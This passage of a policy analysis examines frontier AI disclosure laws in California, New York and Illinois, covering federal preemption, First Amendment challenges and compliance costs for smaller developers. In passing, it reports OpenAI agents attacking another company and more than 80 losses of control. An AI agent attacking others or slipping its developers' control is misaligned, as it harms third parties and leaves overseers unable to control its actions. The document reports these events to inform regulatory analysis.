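| How detailed frameworks should be | The attorney general can sue over a framework that does not comply | Setting a minimum level of detail, or letting an agency set one |
| How to sort information about incidents | Cal OES can decide its own procedures | Nothing |
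| Getting enough information about serious incidents | Cal OES can invite voluntary reports and read those from the public | Making developers report more kinds of incident |
| Stronger evaluation and assessment of models | The Government Operations Agency can set standards for auditors | Making developers hire an auditor or give one access |
| AI that automates its own development | Cal OES can look for signs in the summaries of internal risk | Requiring developers to report on it specifically |

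Most of the stronger measures are in the right-hand column. Ziosi and colleagues do not treat this as a failure of SB 53, which they call a critical first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Some of these writers now work for the institutions concerned. Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, to OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined Cal OES, which can start sorting incident reports without waiting for the legislature.

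## Whether federal preemption or free-speech law could void the duties

Congress could pass a statute that overrides the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois, or a court could decide that the duties compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Neither had happened by 4 December 2026, but a bill in Congress and an appeal in California could each change that within months.

### The executive order of December 2025

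The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute can displace, or *preempt*, a state law on the same subject. Congress can name the state laws it means to displace, or a court can infer preemption, for example when a company cannot obey both laws at once.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information.

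An executive order directs federal officials but cannot repeal a state law. Only the Constitution, treaties, federal statutes and the rules agencies write under those statutes override state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with one of these. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier models, so SB 53 has little to conflict with. The department could argue instead that California is regulating business in other states, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs even though nearly all of them were raised outside the state.

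The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Colorado had already repealed its law by then (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). That law dealt with decisions that discriminate against people. SB 53 does not regulate what a model tells its users, so the FTC's theory would fit it poorly.

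### What the Justice Department has done

The department's best-known target was Colorado. Both the department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state over its AI Act. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a version based on giving notice, which EPIC said removed important safety and testing requirements. The state had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department also took xAI's side against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images.

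On 5 November the department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has taken over the earlier group's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force could still sue California, but challenging state laws is no longer its only purpose. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists criminal enforcement, misuse by foreign states and the department's own civil lawsuits among the task force's concerns. No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to have become public.

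The administration can also discourage a state from passing a law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told a Utah Senate leader that HB 286, a bill much like SB 53, was "unfixable", and that the bill died in the state senate. This pressure does not always work, since New York and Illinois both completed their laws months after the executive order.

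### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal law could set a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which they may not. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days but did not require audits. Under a floor, California's 15-day deadline would shorten to ten days, while New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's annual audit would remain in force. Under a ceiling, New York's deadline would lengthen to ten days and Illinois could no longer require its audit. A ceiling can leave a developer with fewer duties than it has now, even if the federal law is stricter than California's.

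A federal ceiling would also stop states from fixing gaps in their laws. If Congress had reserved the subject for itself, California could not widen its definition of an incident in response to the attack on Hugging Face. If only a federal agency could enforce the national rules, developers would no longer face enforcement by a state attorney general who disagreed with that agency.

Congress has considered several versions of federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes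 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and SB 315. If "new" means obligations that a state adds after the bill passes, SB 53 would remain in force but California could not strengthen it. If it means obligations beyond the federal ones, SB 53's duties could be preempted.

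The bill would leave generally applicable state laws alone, so California's case against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law would probably survive, except for any part that relies on a breach of SB 53.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns section 9(b) into a floor, overriding state laws that protect people less than the federal one but keeping those that protect them more. The full text had not come out by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The summary leaves open the hard question of which laws are "more protective". For example, Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer redact the copy that officials receive. If a federal law required no audit but gave officials unredacted risk assessments, a court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole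 or clause by clause.

At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, criticized a three-year preemption term he said was in the federal bill. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued on the same panel that companies need one consistent standard in all 50 states.

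The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to start again in a new Congress where Democrats will control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their 56–44 Senate majority will be short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump, whose administration wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto a strict federal floor. Democrats have little reason to pass a weak federal ceiling. The most likely outcome for 2027 may be no federal law, which would leave the state duties in place.

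### When the First Amendment limits disclosure

The First Amendment protects people from being made to speak as well as from being silenced, and companies share much of that protection. A developer can therefore ask a court to block a California law that makes it publish a document. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result often depends on which First Amendment test the judge applies.

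| Test | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech in general, unless an exception applies | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The state rarely wins |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Either side can win |
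| *Zauderer* (1985) | Commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The state usually wins |

*Zauderer* applies more clearly to a food's ingredient label than to safety disclosures, because a company's account of a danger mixes facts with judgements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, but it upheld a notice telling phone buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines.

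*X Corp. v. Bonta*, from 2024, is the ruling that most worries defenders of AI disclosure. A California law required social-media companies to report to the state how they moderated content in categories the state chose, including hate speech, racism and misinformation. A lower court allowed the law under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports, because a company that had to explain its treatment of "racism" would first have to take a position on what counts as racism. The judges suggested that the state could still require companies to publish their existing terms of service and moderation policies.

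In another case, the same court blocked a California duty to report on the risks that online services pose to children. It reasoned that the law required businesses "to opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content. This duty resembles SB 53's more closely than the social-media law's does, since it also required companies to assess a danger and describe what they did about it.

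A more recent ruling went the other way. Oregon requires drug makers to report to a state agency on expensive drugs whose prices rise sharply, including the factors behind each rise. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit majority treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the duty under *Central Hudson*, without deciding whether the easier test applied. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought the state was making companies explain their pricing strategy, which he considered more than commercial speech.

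### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The first big legal challenge to an AI disclosure law concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended it during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026, writing that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" had not shown that it was likely to win (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

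California's victory was narrow. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare models on the market. But he hesitated to use *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising and applied *Central Hudson* instead. He found it was too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

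On appeal, xAI argues that the summaries are not commercial speech because they do not propose a sale. It also distinguishes *Stolfi* because Oregon's companies report to the government, whereas AB 2013 makes developers address the public. In a brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) answer that Oregon normally publishes what it receives. They add that a law need not match a company's commercial interests, since a tobacco seller gains nothing by warning about cancer. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for the relaxed test, provided that a law helps accurate product information circulate.

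The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding drug-price and climate disclosure laws, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). A win for California would keep AB 2013 in force while the case continues, without settling whether the law is constitutional.

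### Framework or incident report: which is safer?

No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53, so its prospects must be inferred from these cases.

California has a fair defence of the framework duty. A developer writes the framework itself, describes its own practices and need not adopt the state's opinions or vocabulary. That makes the duty similar to a requirement that companies publish their existing policies, which *X Corp.* suggested a state could impose. The dangers SB 53 covers are physical, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and have little to do with whether a company approves of other people's speech.

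The duty is still vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must address, much as the social-media law listed categories of content. Setting a threshold for a dangerous capability is a judgement, so the threshold is hard to call "purely factual". Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the dispute has become political. Much of the framework also concerns models that nobody outside the company can buy, which makes it harder to call commercial speech. A court that followed the child-safety ruling closely could apply strict scrutiny, and the state would then probably lose.

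Confidential incident reports look safer from free-speech challenges than public disclosures, because they go to an agency and their main facts are simple. Governments have long required such reports about aircraft accidents and workplace injuries. The legal blog post *What you don't know can hurt you* (partoftheappeal) interprets *Stolfi* to mean that the Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to required government reports only when they compel a political or ideological statement. A developer must also explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which takes some judgement, but the Oregon law in *Stolfi* survived even though it required companies to explain their price rises.

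xAI's own argument strengthens this distinction. If the judges accept that reporting to the government differs from addressing the public, the framework duty becomes weaker and the incident duty does not. Confidentiality also helps with trade secrets. Oregon's drug makers claimed that the threat of publication took their property without compensation, and they lost partly because the agency had never published anything they had labelled a trade secret. That claim would be weaker still against SB 53's incident reports.

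The Supreme Court could upset this reasoning. In June it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug makers' appeal in *Stolfi*, according to Moreno's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (2026). xAI had filed a brief supporting the drug makers, and the federal government has backed xAI against two states. If the justices took the case and ruled broadly, even requirements to report to an agency could face a stricter test.

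Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, which would favour more specific duties in SB 53. Asking developers which tests they ran, for how many hours, and with what scores is easier to defend than asking how they approach catastrophic risk, and the answers would give readers more information.

### What the uncertainty does to enforcement

AB 2013, the training-data law, remains in force while xAI appeals, and no court has stopped California from enforcing SB 53. Developers seem to have treated SB 53 as binding. xAI published a framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the duty began, and challenged AB 2013 instead. It may have decided that SB 53 was not worth challenging because it could write the framework as it pleased.

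The uncertainty may affect the attorney general more. A developer facing its first penalty under SB 53 would very likely raise the First Amendment as a defence, so by seeking a $1 million fine the state could risk a court voiding the whole framework duty. This gives Bonta another reason to lead with the Unfair Competition Law, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. There is no public evidence that this influenced his decision in the OpenAI case.

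He could reduce the risk by first suing a developer that had broken a precise promise, because the state would then be punishing what the developer did, using the developer's own rule. A suit claiming that a framework was too vague would be riskier, because the state would be asking a judge to order a company to say more about a disputed subject. But without a new law, such a suit is the state's only way to get more detail.

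A Ninth Circuit decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits. A developer could sue in New York to challenge that state's duties without waiting for the ruling on xAI.

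## Whether disclosure duties protect incumbents

Any disclosure duties that survive Congress and the courts will apply to companies of very different sizes. Opponents of AI regulation often warn that safety laws will protect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from smaller rivals. Defenders of disclosure reply that publishing documents costs too little to keep anyone out of the market. They are mostly right about newcomers, but their argument is weaker for mid-sized challengers.

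### The case that disclosure barely entrenches

The duties reach very few companies. A start-up whose models stay below 10^26 operations has no duties, and one with a bigger model but revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly federal reports from developers of very large models. It expected its thresholds to cover no more than 15 companies, all "well-resourced", according to Paul Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. State legislators also kept the group small. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that California raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in SB 53's passage. New York agreed to replace a test based on computing cost with the same revenue threshold, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains.

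Writing disclosure documents also costs little compared with training a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for AI, put the capital needed for training at around $100 million and rising. A company that can raise that much can pay a few people to write up its safety practices.

Under disclosure duties, a newcomer can train a model, publish a report on the day of release and start selling without anyone's permission. Under a licensing scheme like the one *Certified Safe* examines, it would need a regulator's approval before developing or releasing a frontier model, and established developers could go on selling while it waited.

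So the duties don't stop a company from entering the market, but it's still unclear whether they are an equal burden for a company that has just passed $500 million and one forty times its size.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The nearest figures come from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) by Will Rinehart, a critic of the state bills who writes for the American Enterprise Institute. He asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These are chatbots' guesses, and they are probably high for a pure disclosure law because the June 2025 bill still required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases.

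Official estimates are not much firmer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have made developers report every quarter on their training runs, security, and safety tests, including work planned for the next six months. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours per company if 15 companies shared it. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart notes that three trade groups called this far too low. He also cites a federal review of 200 paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

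Subject to those warnings, the table shows what Rinehart's hours would cost a company with revenue of $500 million and a leader with $20 billion. The two lower wages come from a California impact study that Rinehart quotes. The $1,000 rate for outside lawyers is an assumption. Nobody has published the price of a frontier AI audit, so the last row uses $4.36 million, which a survey of listed American companies found was the average first-year cost of checks on their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

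| First-year work | Cost | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,070 hours at a blended wage of $56.40 | $60,000 | 0.012% | 0.0003% |
| 2,810 hours at a staff lawyer's wage of $100.61 | $283,000 | 0.057% | 0.0014% |
| 2,810 hours at $1,000 for outside lawyers | $2.8 million | 0.56% | 0.014% |
| The same, plus an audit at $4.36 million | $7.2 million | 1.4% | 0.036% |

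Each cost in the table is 40 times as large a share of revenue for the smaller company, because the table assumes both companies pay the same amount. But without an audit, even the highest cost is only about 0.5% of the smaller company's revenue.

The table leaves out safety tests because SB 53 doesn't require any particular test. That makes disclosure cheap, but it also means the law constrains developers only weakly. A developer that promises to study whether novices can plan laboratory work with its model has to pay for the study, while a challenger short of money can promise less. Rules about how to build a system cost more to follow. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, though the Act also regulates such things as data quality and human oversight.

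### Fixed costs and the $500 million line

Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association, told Illinois legislators that startups and smaller companies suffer "disproportionate harm" from burdens that large incumbents absorb more easily. Her testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (2026), mainly attacked the audit requirement, from which companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt. Her objection is stronger for companies just above that threshold.

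A disclosure duty can protect the leading developer even if every covered developer can afford to comply, because a cost that the leader hardly notices may still burden a challenger. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers a heavier duty, under which developers would have to argue from evidence that their systems are safe, and reasons that the few covered developers have the resources to bear the cost. That reasoning doesn't rule out an advantage for the leader.

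The effect on competition depends on whether the cost is big enough to change anyone's plans. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, warns that thresholds like the bill's make companies stop growing just below them, as France's fifty-employee threshold does, leaving fewer challengers to the leaders. If compliance costs $2.8 million and half of any extra revenue is profit, a company must earn $5.6 million above the threshold to cover the cost. Only a company that would otherwise earn between $500 million and $505.6 million a year would therefore gain by staying below it. Including the audit raises the upper end to about $514 million. Few ambitious AI companies will give up growth to stay out of a range that narrow, and splitting the business in two wouldn't help, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

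The start date of the Illinois audit favours the leaders. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that audits begin in January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. OpenAI and Anthropic have about eighteen months from the bill's signing to find an auditor. A company that crosses the revenue threshold in a later year will qualify the following January, because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, and will have until around the start of April. It can anticipate the deadline, but it will be hiring from a small pool of auditors who already have bigger clients.

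The threshold also covers companies outside the AI industry. Out of Control counts about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, and a bank or hospital chain that trained its own frontier model would immediately owe the full duties. The post concedes that nearly all of them will license another developer's model because training one is expensive. It also accepts that the exemption for smaller developers "arguably prevents the law from becoming a moat".

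### Big models with little revenue

Some developers will cross the computing threshold before they have many customers. Responding to the Commerce Department's proposed federal rule, Omaar (2024) warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects. SB 53 partly addresses this concern with its lower tier. A developer with little revenue owes no fine, and an employee could compile in an afternoon the facts the developer must publish about each model.

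Open models are a harder case because anyone can download and change them. Out of Control interprets the bill as requiring the original developer to publish a new report whenever someone else substantially modifies its model, and business groups asked legislators to rule this out. The risk looks small under the Assembly committee's summary of the wording, because the duty falls on a developer that is *deploying* the new or modified model. A start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's model probably isn't covered either, since it hasn't itself used enough computing power to qualify.

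This objection will grow stronger as chips improve, because 10^26 operations will cost less and companies much poorer than today's developers will be able to afford them. Unless legislators raise the threshold, the lower tier will eventually include many small firms.

### Three state laws instead of one

A company that sells across the country must follow California's, New York's and Illinois's laws. Law firms disagree about how much extra work this creates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork".

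The wording of the two laws supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view. Davis Polk notes that New York's framework duty repeats California's. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys American state laws, calls the two texts "nearly identical". A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it everywhere. The deadlines for reporting incidents differ, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, but a company that always reports within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

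Filing is the part of compliance that developers must repeat for each state, since each requires its own summaries of internal risk, and New York and Illinois each require a registration and a fee. If each of those two states took 100 hours of a staff lawyer's time a year, together they would add about $20,000 a year before fees. California's cities and counties can't add to this cost, because SB 53 overrides local regulation of frontier models. The Illinois audit is the larger extra cost.

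### Heavier rules and other people's habits

Disclosure duties might matter less for their current cost than for the rules that follow them. AI Central, an opinion blog, argued in September 2026 that the leading laboratories were using the alarm over the Hugging Face attack to win rules that only they could afford. That month OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and senators were drafting a legal duty of care for frontier developers. AI Central notes that people who release open models often have no central organisation where an evaluator could be placed.

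There is some evidence that one law leads to the next. Illinois added its audit requirement less than ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, and Cooley (2026) suggests that such requirements may be the "next phase" of AI regulation. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may need "additional legislation" in future. Out of Control therefore advises companies that rely on the exemption to plan for it to "narrow or vanish".

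The history fits the theory less well. In both California and New York, disclosure laws replaced stricter proposals, SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. The push in September 2026 followed a cyberattack, not anything a developer had disclosed under SB 53. When the two states changed which companies they covered, they raised the threshold. Any future law will need its own vote and can include its own exemption. Still, defenders of disclosure can't promise that it will stay this cheap if they also hope, in line with the "trust but verify" approach, that it will lead to better and probably stricter rules.

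SB 53 could also make leaders' existing practices the standard for everyone else, because it turns them into law, as Anthropic (2025) noted when it endorsed the bill. Economists call this danger *raising rivals' costs*, because a rule that makes everyone do what the leader already does is free for the leader and expensive for its competitors. Courts could add to the effect. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* suggests that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A newcomer sued after an accident might then have to explain why it tested less than Anthropic did.

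But SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, and a newcomer can copy the best parts of its rivals' documents for free. Most of the leading companies published their frameworks before the law existed, so a court could have used them anyway. Google, Meta and xAI were also among the companies furthest behind in the 2025 transparency index, and all three can easily afford compliance staff.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did to smaller companies

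The best-known case of disclosure duties burdening smaller companies is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 required managers of listed companies to report on their companies' financial controls and outside auditors to examine those controls.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had expected the managers' part to cost about $91,000 a year per company. After the first year, Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. They had spent an average of $4.36 million each, including auditors' fees. Even if companies with more complaints were more likely to respond, the SEC's estimate left out most of the cost.

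Smaller companies paid more for audits relative to their revenue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, against 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion. Much of this gap reflects the fixed cost of any audit, because the SEC kept postponing the new audit for the smallest companies and most of them had not yet had one.

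The economist Peter Iliev measured the effect of section 404 more directly by comparing companies just above and just below the SEC's threshold of $75 million in shares held by outside investors. In a 2010 paper he found that the requirement raised audit fees and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. Some companies seem to have tried to stay below the threshold. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman reported in 2009 that companies below it invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.

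Regulators then made the audit cheaper. In 2007 they replaced the original auditing standard with one that let auditors focus on the riskiest controls. The SEC's later survey found that the average yearly cost fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies below the $75 million line from the audit but still required the managers' report. Two years later it exempted most newly listed companies from the audit for up to five years.

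Congress thus kept the cheap disclosure for small companies but exempted them from the expensive audit that checked it. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that exempt companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies whose auditors had examined their controls.

Illinois's audit will fall on much larger companies than the ones that struggled with section 404. At $500 million in revenue, a bill of $4.36 million is just under 0.9%, which is unlikely to keep a company small. Section 404's early years are more useful as a warning about unclear standards. Bos complains that SB 315 requires audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not yet exist for frontier models. Auditors who don't know how much checking is enough tend to do too much and bill for it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies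 that 2028 leaves enough time to develop standards, and that the audit itself is "relatively modest" because it tests a company only against its own framework. If so, a newcomer with a short framework will also pay for a smaller audit.

### Who supported SB 53 and who opposed it

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the Assembly committee's list of the bill's registered supporters in September 2025. Most other supporters were AI safety groups, labour unions and organisations concerned with children. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and other trade associations opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended.

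In requesting amendments to SB 53, these last three groups, whose members include some of the world's largest technology companies, argued that the bill's duties should depend on a model's danger and not its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a powerful model. Their argument is sound on safety grounds, and the governor's own working group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size. But their change would have put the full duties on small developers too, which is what an incumbent seeking protection would want. Legislators kept the exemption for small developers.

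OpenAI has become much more supportive of state regulation. On 11 August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reports that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought the real aim was to "make the number of bills go down". By July 2026 the company had endorsed Illinois's SB 315, calling it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by adding a duty to monitor models during testing.

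Support for a law is weak evidence that a company has captured it, because several motives could have produced the same press release. Anthropic may have backed SB 53 to protect itself from rivals that cut corners, which is the reason it gave, or because the duties added almost no burden. OpenAI changed its tone over SB 53 a month after its agents had attacked another company, when California's attorney general was already investigating and it had much to gain from looking cooperative. Or both companies may have hoped to make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

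A better test is whether the law has provisions that block rivals. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, backed the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Competitors nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", with some justification, because its advertising restrictions and approval requirements for new products made it harder to take customers from the market leader. SB 53 has no comparable provisions.

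The companies' positions are mixed evidence on whether disclosure duties protect incumbents. Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, which would have added to its own work, and it praised the exemption for startups. But it also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and a lower threshold would cover more newcomers. The endorsements of SB 315 deserve more suspicion, because an audit burdens the next company to cross the bill's threshold more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet NetChoice and other trade groups representing technology giants opposed the bill, so incumbents evidently did not all agree that it would help them.

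### Which features raise the cost of entry

A disclosure duty strong enough to change OpenAI's behaviour might also discourage its future competitors. Some features of a duty create this trade-off, but others do not. The table uses the same two companies as before.

| Feature | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue | Raises the cost of entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
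| Minimum standards for tests | Similar cost for each model | Similar cost for each model | Yes, if the tests are expensive |
| Annual audit | Perhaps several million dollars | Probably more, but a far smaller share | Yes |
| Maximum fine of $10 million | 2% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue | Somewhat, through the risk of honest mistakes |
| Maximum fine of 3% of turnover | $15 million | $600 million | Much less |
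| Wider definition of an incident | A few thousand dollars per report | The same per report, probably with more reports | Hardly |
| Wider whistleblower protection | Mostly the cost of disputes | Mostly the cost of disputes | Hardly |

Standards can raise or lower costs. Running a published set of test questions on a finished model is cheap compared with training it, so requiring every large developer to report its scores on the same questions would add little expense. Requiring each developer to run a trial with hundreds of novices would cost a challenger about as much as a leader. Clear standards also save money that companies would otherwise spend on lawyers and cautious auditors, as the 2007 change to section 404 did.

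Among disclosure duties, audits most clearly raise the cost of entry, though states can reduce this effect by charging smaller companies less. Suppose a state office spent $10 million a year on supervision and audits and divided the bill equally among four companies with revenue of $20 billion each and one with $500 million. Each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of the smallest company's revenue. If the office divided the bill in proportion to revenue instead, the smallest would pay about $62,000.

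With fines, the supposed trade-off comes mostly from setting a flat amount. In the earlier example, a leader gained $83 million by skipping its tests, with a 10% chance that the violation would be detected and proved. A flat fine would have to reach $830 million to remove that gain, which is more than the smallest covered company earns in a year. A fine set as a share of turnover, like the EU's, can deter the leader without threatening the challenger's survival. When California's legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine, they reduced the risk to challengers but made the fine trivial for the leaders.

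A wider definition of an incident costs a company money mainly when something goes wrong. If a report took 40 hours of a staff lawyer's time, it would cost about $4,000. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, which would have cost roughly $320,000 to report, compared with $8,000 for a newcomer that had two. OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models under test would cost a company money even in a year without incidents.

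Whistleblower protection, like incident reporting, already applies to frontier developers of every size. Out of Control warns that it could become a "layoff shield", because an employee facing dismissal could seek a court order on thin evidence and the company could not suspend the order by appealing. That would burden a start-up with fifty staff more than Google. But the business groups that opposed SB 53 said California's general law already protects people who report dangers from AI. If they are right, the new protection adds few disputes that a start-up didn't already face, and extending it to contractors would probably add little burden for a company that doesn't retaliate.
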